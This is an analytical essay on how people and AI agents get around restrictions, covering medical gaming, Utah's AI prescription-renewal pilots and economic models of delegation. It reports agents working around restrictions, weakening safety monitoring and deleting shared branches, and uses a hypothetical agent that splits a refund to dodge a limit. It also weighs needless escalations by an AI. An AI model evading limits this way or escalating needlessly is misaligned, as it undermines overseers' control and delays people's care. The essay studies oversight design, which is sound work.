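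Doctors seem to game selectively. German hospitals receive more money for newborns below certain weights, and staff record some babies as lighter than they are. *First Do No Harm. Then Do Not Cheat* finds that they do this more when more money is at stake, but also when a baby is in poor health for its weight and will probably cost more to treat. If money were the only motive, they would understate the weight of any baby near a threshold. Staff apparently find it easier to cheat when the payment rule seems to undervalue the care, so a cluster of gamed requests may indicate that the rule is wrong for those cases.

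### Damage to the records

Committees use records to revise their lists, and gaming makes those records less reliable. *Indication documentation and indication-based prescribing within electronic prescribing systems*, a systematic review, covers computer systems that ask doctors why they are prescribing a drug. In one study, some prescribers typed nonsense as the reason, and prescribers said this was a way to get through the antimicrobial approval system. In another, prescriptions looked more appropriate when prescribers chose a reason from a menu than when they typed one, but the odds that the reason was accurate were a quarter as high.

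Two other studies in the review found fewer orders with an inappropriate reason but no change in total use of the drugs. Appropriate prescriptions may have replaced inappropriate ones, or doctors may have kept prescribing as before and learned which reasons to enter.

False diagnoses recorded to get approval can make a restricted drug look more effective than it is. Suppose a listed antibiotic cures 75% of patients with pneumonia and a restricted one cures 70%. Doctors give the restricted drug to 100 patients who have pneumonia, and 70 recover. They also give it to 50 patients who have a passing fever, record "pneumonia" to get approval, and all 50 recover. The records show 120 recoveries in 150 cases of pneumonia, or 80%. A committee that trusted these records would replace the listed drug with the less effective restricted one.

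A workaround hides the problem with a restriction. If surgeons wait until 10 p.m., the daytime specialists receive fewer requests, and the committee may conclude that the restriction suits surgeons well. Likewise, the online shop's agent might get around its $50 limit by splitting the $80 refund for the cracked kettle into refunds of $50 and $30. The log would then contain two permitted refunds and no escalation, so the shop would have no sign that its limit is too low for kettles.

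### When gaming pays

Ignoring conscience for a moment, a false request is worth making when

extra chance of approval × value of approval + value of time saved > chance of being caught × penalty

Suppose a doctor thinks a drug is worth $500 to a patient. An honest request has a 60% chance of success, and a false one has a 95% chance because it matches the insurer's criteria exactly. The extra 35 points are worth $175. The honest request also takes two more hours of calls and letters, which cost $200 at $100 an hour, so a false request is worth $375 more in all. To outweigh this gain, the penalty would have to exceed $37,500 if the insurer catches 1% of false requests, or $3,750 if it catches 10%.

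The gain from gaming is therefore largest when an honest request is slow, when approval depends on the requester's word, and when nobody checks afterwards. An insurer can address any of these conditions. If an honest request took no longer than a false one, the gain would drop to $175. If the insurer took the deciding fact from a laboratory report, lying about it would no longer raise the chance of approval, even if the penalty were small.

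Doctors' answers to hypothetical cases fit the left side of this formula. Werner found that 11% of physicians would support misrepresenting a patient's symptoms, and according to Relias Media, they were more willing to do so when the illness was serious, when an appeal would take hours instead of minutes, and when it would probably fail. The evidence fits the right side less well, because in the survey by Wynia and colleagues, doctors who worried more about prosecution for fraud were no less likely to game. They may have thought the chance of being caught was close to zero, or gaming may have made them worry.

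### Which remedies have evidence

The case for a faster honest route rests mostly on those hypothetical answers, but the remedy is still attractive because it also helps honest requesters. Peter Ubel, a co-author of the Philadelphia survey, warns in UChicago Medicine's *Study shows public support for doctors who deceive insurers* that insurers could instead respond to deception by tightening their rules, which would set off a vicious cycle. In the formula, each new document they demand from everyone adds to the burden of an honest request.

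Replacing the requester's word with a measurement has better support, which comes from liver transplants. Before March 2002, American patients in intensive care went ahead of all other patients on the local waiting list. Transplant centers decided whom to admit to intensive care, so they could move their own patients up the list by admitting them. The *Chicago Tribune* reported that some supposed intensive care patients at the University of Illinois had spent weekends at home, and that one was having dinner in a restaurant when a liver became available. From March 2002, priority depended on a score calculated from three blood tests, and intensive care no longer counted.

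Snyder (2010), in *Gaming the Liver Transplant Market*, compared the year before the change with the year after.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All transplant patients who came from intensive care | 24.4% | 13.4% |
| In areas with one transplant center | 13.8% | 10.4% |
| In areas with several centers | 26.8% | 14.1% |
| Average score of all transplant patients (higher is sicker) | 18.3 | 20.0 |

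Patients receiving liver transplants were slightly sicker after the change, yet far fewer of them were in intensive care. The drop was largest where centers competed for the same livers and so had the most to gain from gaming. This pattern is difficult to explain without gaming.

Snyder found no sign that the gaming had diverted livers from the sickest patients. Competing centers apparently each moved their own sickest patients up, and the effects roughly canceled out. The gaming still wasted intensive care beds and pressured honest centers to join in, because their patients would otherwise have fallen behind.

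Measured criteria can't cover every patient, so they need an exception route, and the pressure to game them may move there. The criteria for heart transplants in the United States are now largely objective, but *High Rate of Transplantation Before Review of Status Exception Requests* (Ahn, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026) reports that 30 to 40% of listings use an exception. A patient gets the higher priority as soon as the center requests an exception, and a regional board reviews the request later. Of 11,508 patients with such requests between 2018 and 2025, 3,007 (26.1%) received a heart before the board received the paperwork. The board eventually denied 174 of those requests.

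A denied request isn't necessarily dishonest. But these denials came after the transplants, too late to change who received the hearts. Ahn and colleagues estimate that if these patients had kept their ordinary priority, more than 11,000 other candidates could have been offered one of the hearts. That figure isn't a count of lost transplants, because each heart can go to only one person. Late denials can still deter false requests, but only if centers face consequences for making them.

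Economists have tested audits in the laboratory. In *Dishonesty in health care practice* (Hennig-Schmidt, Jürges and Wiesen, 2019), participants reported newborns' weights and earned more for some weights than for others, as German hospitals do. Random audits with fines reduced false reports overall, but false reports that an audit couldn't identify as fraudulent became more common. *The effects of audits and fines on upcoding in neonatology* (Groß, Jürges and Wiesen, 2021) found that audits that were unlikely to catch anyone reduced false reports only if they came with fines. With fines in place, auditing more often reduced false reports only if participants couldn't switch to a less profitable lie that was undetectable.

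The stakes in these games were modest, whereas a real doctor who lies could lose a career. Still, it is plausible that doctors would switch to false claims that are harder to check. If an insurer audits laboratory results, doctors will probably submit fewer false ones, but they may falsely report severe pain more often, because no laboratory test can verify it.

### When software writes the requests

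Some doctors now use language models to draft their requests and appeals, and insurers also use software to review what they receive. Drafting software makes both honest and dishonest requests easier to write. Making honest requests easier should reduce gaming, and it could help patients who currently lose a drug because nobody fills in the form.

The number of appeals could rise a great deal if drafting one took no effort. In 2024, people appealed about 115 of every 1,000 refusals under Medicare Advantage. If they appealed every refusal, reviewers would have almost nine times as many appeals to decide. An insurer would have to hire more people, let the queue grow or hand more of the work to software.

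If doctors filed many more requests, each one would also be weaker evidence of a strong case. Suppose 100 patients have a strong case for a drug and 100 have a weak one. When each letter takes hours, doctors might write letters for 80 of the strong cases and 20 of the weak ones, so four in five requests are strong. If software writes a fluent letter for all 200 patients, only half are. A reviewer who kept approving nearly everything would then approve about 100 weak requests instead of about 20.

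Software could make these requests more or less accurate. A program that copies facts from the medical record should make fewer mistakes than the callers Linkin and colleagues studied. But a language model given the insurer's criteria and asked for a persuasive letter may write that the patient failed on a cheaper drug because successful letters usually say so. If that claim is untrue and the doctor signs without reading, the insurer receives a false request, even though nobody meant to lie. A second model that reviews only the letter would probably approve it. The reviewing software needs to check the medical record, using the letter as a guide to what to look for.

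### Agents that get around a restriction

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping. The same month, ABC News reported that OpenAI had described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

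An agent's workaround is weaker evidence than a doctor's that a rule is bad, because the two get around rules for different reasons. The doctor usually understands the rule, thinks it is wrong for this patient, and takes some personal risk by breaking it. An agent has no patient of its own and doesn't risk losing a license. If its training rewarded finished tasks, it may respond to a refusal much as it would to a broken connection, by trying another way. It may also have misread how much an instruction permits, or be following text that an attacker planted.

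Fines and professional shame won't deter an agent, but its operator can test and train it in ways that a hospital can't use on doctors. The operator can give the agent the same blocked task 1,000 times, count how often it stops, escalates or finds a way around, and then train it on the results. The laboratory audits suggest that penalizing only the workarounds a monitor detects could favor the ones it misses. An agent can also try many paths in the time a surgeon spends waiting for 10 o'clock, so it may soon use a gap that few doctors would bother with.

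The three remedies still apply to the shop's agent and its $80 kettle. The shop can set the limit per order instead of per payment, so that the agent can't avoid it by splitting the refund. If refunds above $50 require a photo of the damage, the software should check that the customer uploaded one and ignore the agent's statement that she did. When the shop trains or scores the agent, it should count a justified escalation as a success, because if only completed refunds count, the agent is never rewarded for escalating honestly.

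## An AI prescriber with a fixed drug list: the Utah pilots

In January 2026, an AI system run by Doctronic began handling prescription renewals in Utah. It may renew only drugs on a fixed list of about 190, and Doctronic must send doubtful cases to a doctor. This is the closest yet to a trial of an allowlisted agent in medicine, although doctors were still checking every renewal in August.

Normally a doctor or another licensed professional has to authorize a prescription renewal. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can set aside state rules for one company for up to a year at a time, if the agency that regulates the field agrees. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law doesn't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, but that the FDA has signaled it doesn't plan to intervene. The pilot's terms are in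 the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title.

### From pill bottle to pharmacy

Suppose a man in Utah has no refills left for lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. He opens Doctronic's website, proves his identity and uploads a photo of his pill bottle. Software reads the label and checks that the name matches. It then looks him up in Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacies' dispensing records. If Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a doctor. Otherwise the AI asks him what the drug is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. If it finds no problem, it recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days.

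Doctronic's AI can only renew a prescription or escalate the case. It can't start a drug, change a dose or swap one drug for another, whereas a hospital pharmacist who can't fill an order often substitutes a similar drug. The AI escalates when a case falls outside its guidelines, when the information conflicts, or when the patient's condition suggests that the drug may be causing problems. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point, and the pharmacist can send a renewal back to one of Doctronic's doctors.

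The signed list has 192 entries and excludes controlled substances, injected drugs and short courses of antibiotics. Each entry gives the drug's name, one or two diseases and a class such as "cardiovascular", but no dose or conditions specific to that drug. At UC San Diego Health, about a quarter of the entries had a written qualifier, but in Utah the same general rules originally covered both melatonin and apixaban, a blood thinner that can cause dangerous bleeding.

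The agreement sets out three phases of review by doctors.

| Phase | Patients | Review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone later | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The state has since tightened the first step. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Doctronic now needs 250 reviewed prescriptions in each group of medications before that group can move to phase two. This is a considerable improvement because, under the original rule, 240 of the 250 reviews might have been for drugs such as blood pressure pills and only 10 for blood thinners. Ten renewals without a mistake are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 26%, whereas 250 without a mistake would put it below about 1.2%. But even a group can be too broad.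 Aspirin and apixaban are in the same group on the list, and renewing aspirin without mistakes is little evidence that Doctronic can do the same with apixaban.

### Requests that nobody counts

Doctronic must report each month how many renewal requests its AI accepted and how many it denied. Unlisted drugs probably appear in neither figure, because the system, according to IT Brief UK, retrieves the patient's prescription history and then shows only the medications that qualify. If the man who takes lisinopril also takes warfarin, an older blood thinner that isn't on the list, he has no way to request it, and the log would record only his request for lisinopril. The agreement also defines the AI's approval rate as a share of "eligible" requests, which fits this reading.

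Some patients drop out even earlier, when the software can't read a label or match the name on it. They get an email address for technical support, not an appointment with a doctor. The agreement doesn't require Doctronic to count them separately.

The published escalation figures therefore seem to cover only cases in which the drug is on the list but the patient's circumstances call for a doctor. Leaving out the other cases that fall outside the system's limits is a serious gap, because in the Medicare study probably no one made a request for most of the people who lost a drug.

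In one respect, though, Utah's list is less restrictive than an insurer's. A closed formulary removes coverage for an unlisted drug, while a patient who can't renew warfarin through Doctronic can still go to a regular doctor. The list does harm only if the patient has no other practical way to get the drug. Many people may be in that position, since the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) cites an estimate that 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. Doctronic already retrieves each patient's history, so it could easily count the unlisted drugs and ask a month later whether the patient was able to renew them.

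### The first results

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommendations and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the rest. They considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

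| Outcome per 100 requests | Number |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal, doctor agreed | 65 or 66 |
| AI recommended renewal, doctor wanted more information | 6 or 7 |
| AI escalated, doctor agreed | 19 |
| AI escalated, doctor thought it needless | 9 |

In *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical board, officials described the system as generally overcautious, "which is good". The table supports this only weakly, because it shows 9 needless escalations but also 6 or 7 recommendations that the doctor considered premature. Assuming the doctors would have renewed every prescription they thought the AI had escalated needlessly, they would have renewed about 74 of the 100, compared with the AI's 72. The AI was therefore about as willing to renew as the doctors were, but it chose partly different patients.

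Some accounts give an agreement rate of 97%, which counts a recommendation as appropriate if either of two doctors accepted it. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, a second doctor reviewed the recommendations the first had questioned and in most cases saw no need for more information. Of every 100 recommendations, the first doctor accepted 91, the second accepted about 6 of the other 9, and both questioned about 3.

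This is a generous way to count, because the second doctor apparently didn't review the 91. Suppose the second doctor had read all 100 and been as strict as the first, questioning 9 of them. Three of those would be the ones the first doctor also questioned and the other 6 would come from the 91, leaving 85 that satisfied both doctors. The agreement rate could be 97%, 91% or 85%, depending on whether a renewal needs the approval of either doctor, the first doctor or both.

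Officials also told the board that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. That is reassuring if the doctors are usually right and differ only on close calls. But if doctors often disagree about the same record, agreement with a doctor is a poor measure of whether a renewal was safe.

The reviewers were also Doctronic's own doctors. The state has started an independent evaluation, but the published figures don't come from it. Neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget gives the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. If there were 100 requests, 72 of which led to recommendations, the true agreement rate could plausibly be from about 82% to 96%. With 500 requests, the range would be about 88% to 94%.

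Another weakness is that the doctors judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, and a larger sample would not fix this. Suppose a woman asks to renew an antidepressant but doesn't mention that a specialist recently diagnosed her with bipolar disorder, which can make antidepressants risky. If the AI recommends renewal and the doctor agrees after reading the same answers, the case counts as a success. As in the approval calls that Linkin and colleagues studied, a reviewer who sees only the requester's version can't detect that kind of error.

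### What "overcautious" is worth

In a data sheet quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026), the state calls overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. Patients the AI escalated got a telehealth appointment with a human, so a needless escalation took some of their time but was not a refusal. The reported results do not show whether patients attended these appointments or whether they ran out of pills first.

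Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals in light of these cases. That would help if the AI could learn to tell the 9 needless escalations from the 19 warranted ones. If it just approved more of these cases at random, about two-thirds of the extra renewals would be ones a doctor wanted to look at.

Doctronic seems to have some financial reason to escalate fewer patients, although the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says it writes agreements so that a company gains nothing by doing so. Doctronic charges $4 for a renewal in the early phase, according to IT Brief UK, and normally sells a video visit for $39, but patients in the pilots can have a telehealth consultation for free. Each patient whom the AI doesn't escalate therefore saves the company a doctor's time, and that saving will matter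 more once doctors stop reviewing every case.

About three months into the pilot, the office reported on its page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it had heard of no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the risk in each disagreement between its AI and a doctor as no higher than "minor-to-moderate". A third-party report on deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave identified potential vulnerabilities, though the office thought typical users were unlikely to be harmed. The lack of incidents is weak evidence of safety at this scale. If one renewal in 1,000 caused serious harm, there would still be a 78% chance of seeing none in 250, even without a doctor checking each one first.

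### The medical board's objection

On April 20, eleven of the fourteen members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter calling on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of the pilot only after it went live. They argued that every refill needs a new clinical decision, because the dose may need adjusting or a new drug may interact with the old one, and that patients who renew without one can stay on the wrong treatment for months or years.

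The state refused the next day. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Division of Professional Licensing and the AI office pointed out that a doctor was reviewing every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. They also said that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and suggested many changes. Doctors' review is a good answer for phase one, but it doesn't address whether the AI should later renew these drugs without that review.

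The American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members, urged the board in June to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor who is also on the state's healthcare AI advisory group, warned of "scope creep", where a vendor may be able to make large changes to a system already in use with less scrutiny than it faced at the start. Doctronic hopes to add drugs, including injected ones for diabetes, once it has shown that the system is safe. Expanding an allowlist gradually is reasonable, but only if each new drug gets at least as much scrutiny as the first ones did.

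A patient's own doctor may never hear about a renewal. Doctronic leaves it to patients to tell their doctors, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), although it does send the refill data to Surescripts, where a connected records system can retrieve it.

### Did the list already exclude the risky drugs?

In its May 6 memo, the state considered whether Doctronic should need a patient's full medical record before renewing a drug. Surescripts data can show that a patient collected a drug, but not the patient's kidney function or why a hospital changed the dose. The strictest of three options would have let the AI renew a drug only if it could retrieve the patient's record or the patient agreed to a free telehealth appointment. The state preferred to have Doctronic recommend these steps, let patients decline, and document their reasons.

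The main argument was that the list already excluded the drugs for which full records matter most. According to the memo, the list leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. If that were right, a patient's full record would add little.

But other parts of the same memo undermine this argument. The office explains why records are useful by mentioning kidney tests for people on metformin, liver tests for people on statins, thyroid tests, and a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder in someone taking a common type of antidepressant. Metformin, five statins, the thyroid drug levothyroxine and several antidepressants of that type were all on the list. The office also concedes that missing information matters most in treating chronic disease, which is what the pilot is for.

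The memo then proposes new restrictions on drugs that the list had already let through.

| Drug | Proposed restriction |
|---|---|
| Flecainide (heart rhythm) | Remove from the list |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban, clopidogrel (blood clots) | Questions about bleeding before each refill; current laboratory results on file; doctor's visit at about day 90, then review twice a year |
| Prednisone (inflammation), long-term use | Doctor's visit at day 60, then every three months |
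| Methylprednisolone and prednisone, short courses | No renewal by the AI alone |
| Chlorthalidone (blood pressure) | Blood test within 30 days of the first refill; doctor's visit at day 90 |

A rule requiring current laboratory results for apixaban implies that part of the medical record matters for that drug. So the state's claim was wrong about the original list, though it would be closer to the truth once these restrictions applied. Several Utah-licensed doctors and pharmacists had also reviewed that list and recommended removing some other drugs. Flecainide came up only through public criticism from members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards.

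The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has since removed flecainide from the list, along with butalbital, a habit-forming sedative in some headache pills. Doctronic had described its list as focusing on drugs with low potential for abuse. The office's published account of contract changes doesn't include the laboratory tests or extra visits, so it is unclear how many of the other proposals are in force.

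Still, the strictest option would have had drawbacks. The office argues that ordinary renewals often get little scrutiny, as when a doctor covering for a colleague approves a queue of them. Many renewals probably fall short of the standard the medical board describes in its letter. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the amount last dispensed, without a doctor's approval. But the office acknowledges that a pharmacist usually sees the patient in person and may know their history.

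The proposed restrictions seem a better compromise than demanding a full record for everyone. They put the burden on patients taking blood thinners rather than on someone renewing an allergy pill. They would also leave more cases outside what the AI can handle, because a patient on apixaban without a recent blood test would no longer qualify. If Doctronic applies them, the escalation rate could rise above 28% without the AI becoming more cautious.

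### Psychiatric drugs and acne creams

*Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Utah had pilots with four companies whose AI handles prescriptions. The AI systems from Doctronic, August AI and Legion Health renew prescriptions, and Nolla Health's can also write new ones.

Legion's pilot covers only psychiatric drugs for long-term use, such as common antidepressants. The Utah Department of Commerce excludes controlled drugs and antipsychotics, and requires the AI to escalate at any sign of suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects. Excluding antipsychotics is prudent, but it means the pilot can't help the patients who suffered most from interrupted treatment in Maine and New Hampshire. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that urgent cases are supposed to reach a provider's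 queue within "24 business hours". With eight-hour business days, that could be three working days, which is slow for an urgent case.

Nolla's pilot, approved in October, lets an AI diagnose mild or moderate acne and choose among a few creams and gels, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. The service starts at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The AI may not order pills, and it must block or escalate patients who are under 18, are pregnant or breastfeeding, or have severe acne. Acne is especially common among teenagers, so the age limit alone excludes many people who might want the service.

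Acne is a sensible starting point, because a wrong cream rarely does lasting damage and a patient can usually wait for a doctor. But a first prescription brings back the problem of substitution. A patient whose acne needs tablets may get a cream because the AI can prescribe only creams. A doctor reviewing the case might approve it, since the cream is harmless and suits many people with acne. Clindamycin is an antibiotic, so resistance could grow if the AI often prescribes it across thousands of patients.

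The later pilots have stricter targets than Doctronic's original agreement, which uses how often the AI and doctors agree as a benchmark but sets no figure. Legion needs more than 98% agreement over its first 250 requests and more than 99% over the next 1,000. For pilots like Nolla's, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires two independent doctors to approve every prescription at first. The company can apply to move on from this stage after at least 95% agreement and no missed "hard stops", the conditions that should always block a prescription. Doctronic's 91% would miss all of these agreement targets, and its 97% would meet only the 95% one. For a target to be meaningful, the agreement must therefore also specify how to count cases on which two doctors disagree.

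"No missed hard stops" is also weaker evidence than it sounds. If 100 patients use the service and only two are pregnant, a perfect record on pregnancy means only that the AI caught two cases. Nolla could get much better evidence by testing the system on several hundred invented patients, including some who mention a pregnancy only in passing or contradict themselves about it.

### What the pilots have not measured

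The state planned to track adherence, timeliness, safety, workflow and cost in Doctronic's pilot, but so far it has published mainly how often doctors agree with the AI. The office acknowledged in its status update that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases. As of August, Doctronic was still in phase one. Its first 12-month term ended in October, and the office says that continuing the pilot requires a new decision.

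Nobody has reported whether patients who used the AI took their medicine more regularly or had better-controlled blood pressure. Nor has anyone reported how many people came for a drug that wasn't on the list, or what they did next. The results also don't cover the AI working alone, which is the point of the pilots. In phase three, patients may answer the AI's questions in the same way, but there will usually be no doctor to ask for the missing blood test.

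The state could measure most of this by copying the Medicare lottery. If more people want the service than doctors can review in phase one, Doctronic could offer it to a random half of them and put the rest on a waiting list. After six months, the state could compare how many people in each group had run out of pills, been to the hospital or stayed on a drug that a doctor would have stopped. The comparison should include the people whose drugs weren't on the list, because the current reports leave them out.

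## When restriction improves safety: the argument and its premises

A randomized waiting list in Utah could show whether one drug list does more good than harm. To predict the answer for other agents, one has to know what it depends on. The argument that an allowlist makes an agent safer has five premises:

1. Some of the actions the agent would choose outside the list are harmful.
2. The list and its reviewer stop most of these.
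3. The good choices they also stop or delay cost less than the harm they prevent.
4. Few cases go round the list.
5. What holds for formularies holds for agents.

The first four premises would be enough if people had measured them for deployed agents. People mostly haven't, so much of the evidence has to come from medicine, which is why the argument also needs the fifth premise.

### The balance for one outside case

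The simplest alternative to a list with a reviewer is to let the agent do as it chooses. Compared with that, the gain from the list in a single outside case is

gain = b(1 − a)H − (1 − b)[gD + (1 − g)L] − c

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *b* | Share of outside choices that are harmful | 0.05 |
| *H* | Harm done by a harmful choice | 100 |
| *a* | Chance that the reviewer approves a harmful choice | 0.1 |
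| *g* | Chance that the reviewer approves a good choice | 0.9 |
| *D* | Cost of delaying a good choice | 1 |
| *L* | Loss when the reviewer refuses a good choice | 10 |
| *c* | Cost of one review | 0.5 |

*H*, *D*, *L* and *c* must be in the same unit, such as dollars. In the example, 5 of every 100 outside choices are harmful. The reviewer stops 4.5 of them on average, which prevents 450 of harm. Of the 95 good choices, 85.5 go ahead late at a cost of 1 each, and the reviewer wrongly refuses 9.5 at a cost of 10 each. Together, these delays and refusals cost 180.5, and the reviews themselves cost 50. The net gain is 219.5, or about 2.2 per case.

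Now suppose the reviewer is overloaded, approves half of the harmful choices and takes so long that delay does five times as much harm as before (*a* = 0.5, *D* = 5). The list prevents 2.5 of harm per case but causes 5.7, a net increase of about 3.2. The slower review alone would turn the earlier net benefit into a net harm of 1.2, while the careless approvals alone would leave a net benefit of 0.2.

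The number of cases outside the allowlist doesn't appear in the formula. Ten times as many cases, with the same mix of good and harmful choices, would make the total gain or loss ten times as large but wouldn't change whether it was a gain or a loss. More cases can change the sign only by making the reviewer slower or more careless, which raises *D* and *a*.

Escalating more cases to human reviewers tends to increase both delays and careless approvals. In the model in *Queue & AI* (2026), time spent checking one draft keeps other tasks waiting, so a reviewer has to weigh careful reading against the queue. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that skimming is a rational choice when the consequences of a missed fault feel remote. Telling an overloaded reviewer to read more carefully may therefore just replace careless approvals with longer delays. Reviewers also get tired, as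 the testers in Anthropic's study seemed to, and *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) concludes that more escalation improves safety up to a point and then reduces it.

Moving harmless actions onto the list helps even if the reviewer isn't busy. Suppose 40 of the 95 good choices are of a kind that is always safe. Listing them avoids an average loss of 2.4 each from delay, refusal and review, which raises the total gain from 219.5 to 315.5.

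A company can also ban an action with no exceptions. The gain is then *bH* − (1 − *b*)*L*, which in the example is a loss of 4.5, worse than having no list. But a ban can do better than a bad reviewer when the harm is large. If *H* were 1,000, the ban would gain 40.5 per case, compared with 19.3 for the overloaded reviewer and 42.7 for a careful one. Anthropic does something similar in Claude Code's auto mode, where it designed the automatic reviewer never to approve sending code or secrets to outsiders. Users who want to send them must leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

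Another option is to review only some cases. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models an agent whose unreviewed mistakes contribute to later ones, so harm per action rises with the share of actions left unreviewed. If that harm starts above the cost of a review, the best policy is to review everything. If it starts at a third of that cost, the cheapest policy in the paper's example is to review about a fifth of actions. The model is conceptual and not based on measurements, and it seems to assume, optimistically, that a review always catches the mistake.

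### How economists think about limiting an agent

Economists have studied this kind of problem since the 1970s. *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (Hajiaghayi and Shin, 2025) traces it to Bengt Holmström. In Holmström's model, a principal (whoever delegates the decision) chooses a set of permitted actions, and an agent, which could be an employee or a company, picks one of them. The agent knows something about the situation that the principal doesn't, but its goals differ slightly from the principal's. The principal can't reward the agent according to the result, so it can influence the agent's choice only by deciding which actions to permit. Permitting more actions makes more use of the agent's knowledge, but also lets the agent do more damage in pursuing its own goals.

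For example, suppose the fair refund at the online shop is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $100. The agent can tell what is fair but always tries to pay $10 more, and the shop's loss grows with the square of the error. The best limit is then $90. It restricts the agent whenever the fair refund is more than $80, and in those cases the fair refund averages $90, so the limit is too low about as often as it is too high. If the agent tried to overpay by $20, the best limit would be $80, and if it had no bias, the shop wouldn't need a limit. Holmström showed more generally that the agent should get more discretion as its preferences move closer to the principal's.

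The best set can be more complicated than a single range like "up to $90". Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, described the best set in general and found that it is a single range when the preferences are close enough. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) finds that the best rule can permit one default action and a separate range of discretion, with a forbidden gap between them. Suppose the shop's default is a $10 credit, and the agent would like to pay $30 even in the weakest cases. Any amount between $10 and $50 is closer to $30 than $10 is, so if the shop permitted $40, the agent would pay $40 to customers with hardly any complaint. If the only alternatives to $10 start at $50, the agent sticks to $10 in those cases.

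None of these rules includes a reviewer. Halac and Yared (2020), in *Commitment versus Flexibility with Costly Verification*, add one by letting the principal pay to check what the agent knows. If the cost is low enough, the best arrangement for an agent biased toward higher actions is a threshold with an escape clause. The agent acts freely below the threshold and has to ask for verification to go above it. This is close to the shop's $50 limit with a manager who reviews requests to exceed it. But a manager who approves requests without reading them isn't verifying anything, so the result doesn't support that kind of exception route.

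Two results that Hajiaghayi and Shin describe also suggest that a good reviewer can offer a guarantee that a list can't. In *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (Kleinberg and Kleinberg, 2018), the principal can see how good the proposed action is, and a simple pass mark guarantees at least half of what the principal could get with full information. A 2024 paper by Khodabakhsh, Pountourakis and Taggart studies a principal who can't see this and must allow or forbid actions in advance. No such rule can guarantee any fixed share of the ideal. These are worst-case results, so a sensible list may do much better in practice.

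The theory fits AI agents imperfectly because it assumes an agent that is well informed but has the wrong goals. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) points out that most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, although they can still be misaligned in other ways. An agent that deletes the wrong database may have the same goal as its user but be mistaken about which database it is looking at. Under Holmström's model, an agent with the right goals should have complete freedom, which would be a bad idea for an agent that makes this kind of mistake.

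### Harmful choices outside the list

The first premise is the easiest to support. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic describes an agent that started deleting branches (separate lines of work on a program) on the shared server after a user asked it to "clean up old branches". Another agent, told to cancel "my job", picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it without knowing whose it was.

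*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) proves that a person should be willing to delegate *every* decision to an idealized AI agent only if the agent's values match the person's almost perfectly. Delegating some decisions can make sense under much weaker conditions, which is a reason to choose which decisions to delegate.

If newer models make fewer harmful choices and nothing else changes, the list protects less but causes the same delays. In the example, the list breaks even when 2.6% of outside choices are harmful, and at 1% it loses about 1.5 per case. But people also give better agents more power, which raises *H*. If *H* rose to 1,000 as *b* fell to 1%, the list would gain 6.6 per case. The operator also can't assume that *b* has fallen just because the agent has improved in general, since *b* covers only choices outside the list, and those cases become more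 unusual as the list improves. To estimate *b*, the operator would have to sample the outside choices and have someone examine them properly.

### How many of them the reviewer stops

The best objection to the second premise is that the result is what matters, and neither a list nor a review assesses it. Someone who approves steps one at a time can miss the harm the steps do together, as with the combined permissions that Parisel describes.

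Showing reviewers the relevant evidence seems to reduce unsafe approvals a great deal. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tested this on approvals where earlier steps determined whether the next one was dangerous, and most of the reduction came from providing the evidence at all. Summarizing the likely consequence was associated with a further reduction and faster decisions, though the size of that effect is uncertain. The paper also warns that a confident but wrong summary could mislead reviewers, and that an interface hasn't succeeded if it makes people reject everything.

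*Shall We Approve?* (2026) measured both kinds of error with a model as the reviewer, using dangerous commands from coding agents, each paired with a closely matched harmless one. The last column of the table gives the formula's result for these rates, with the rate of harm as a rough stand-in for *a* and the example values for everything else.

| What the reviewer saw | Harm from dangerous commands | Harmless twins blocked | Gain per outside case |
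|---|---|---|---|
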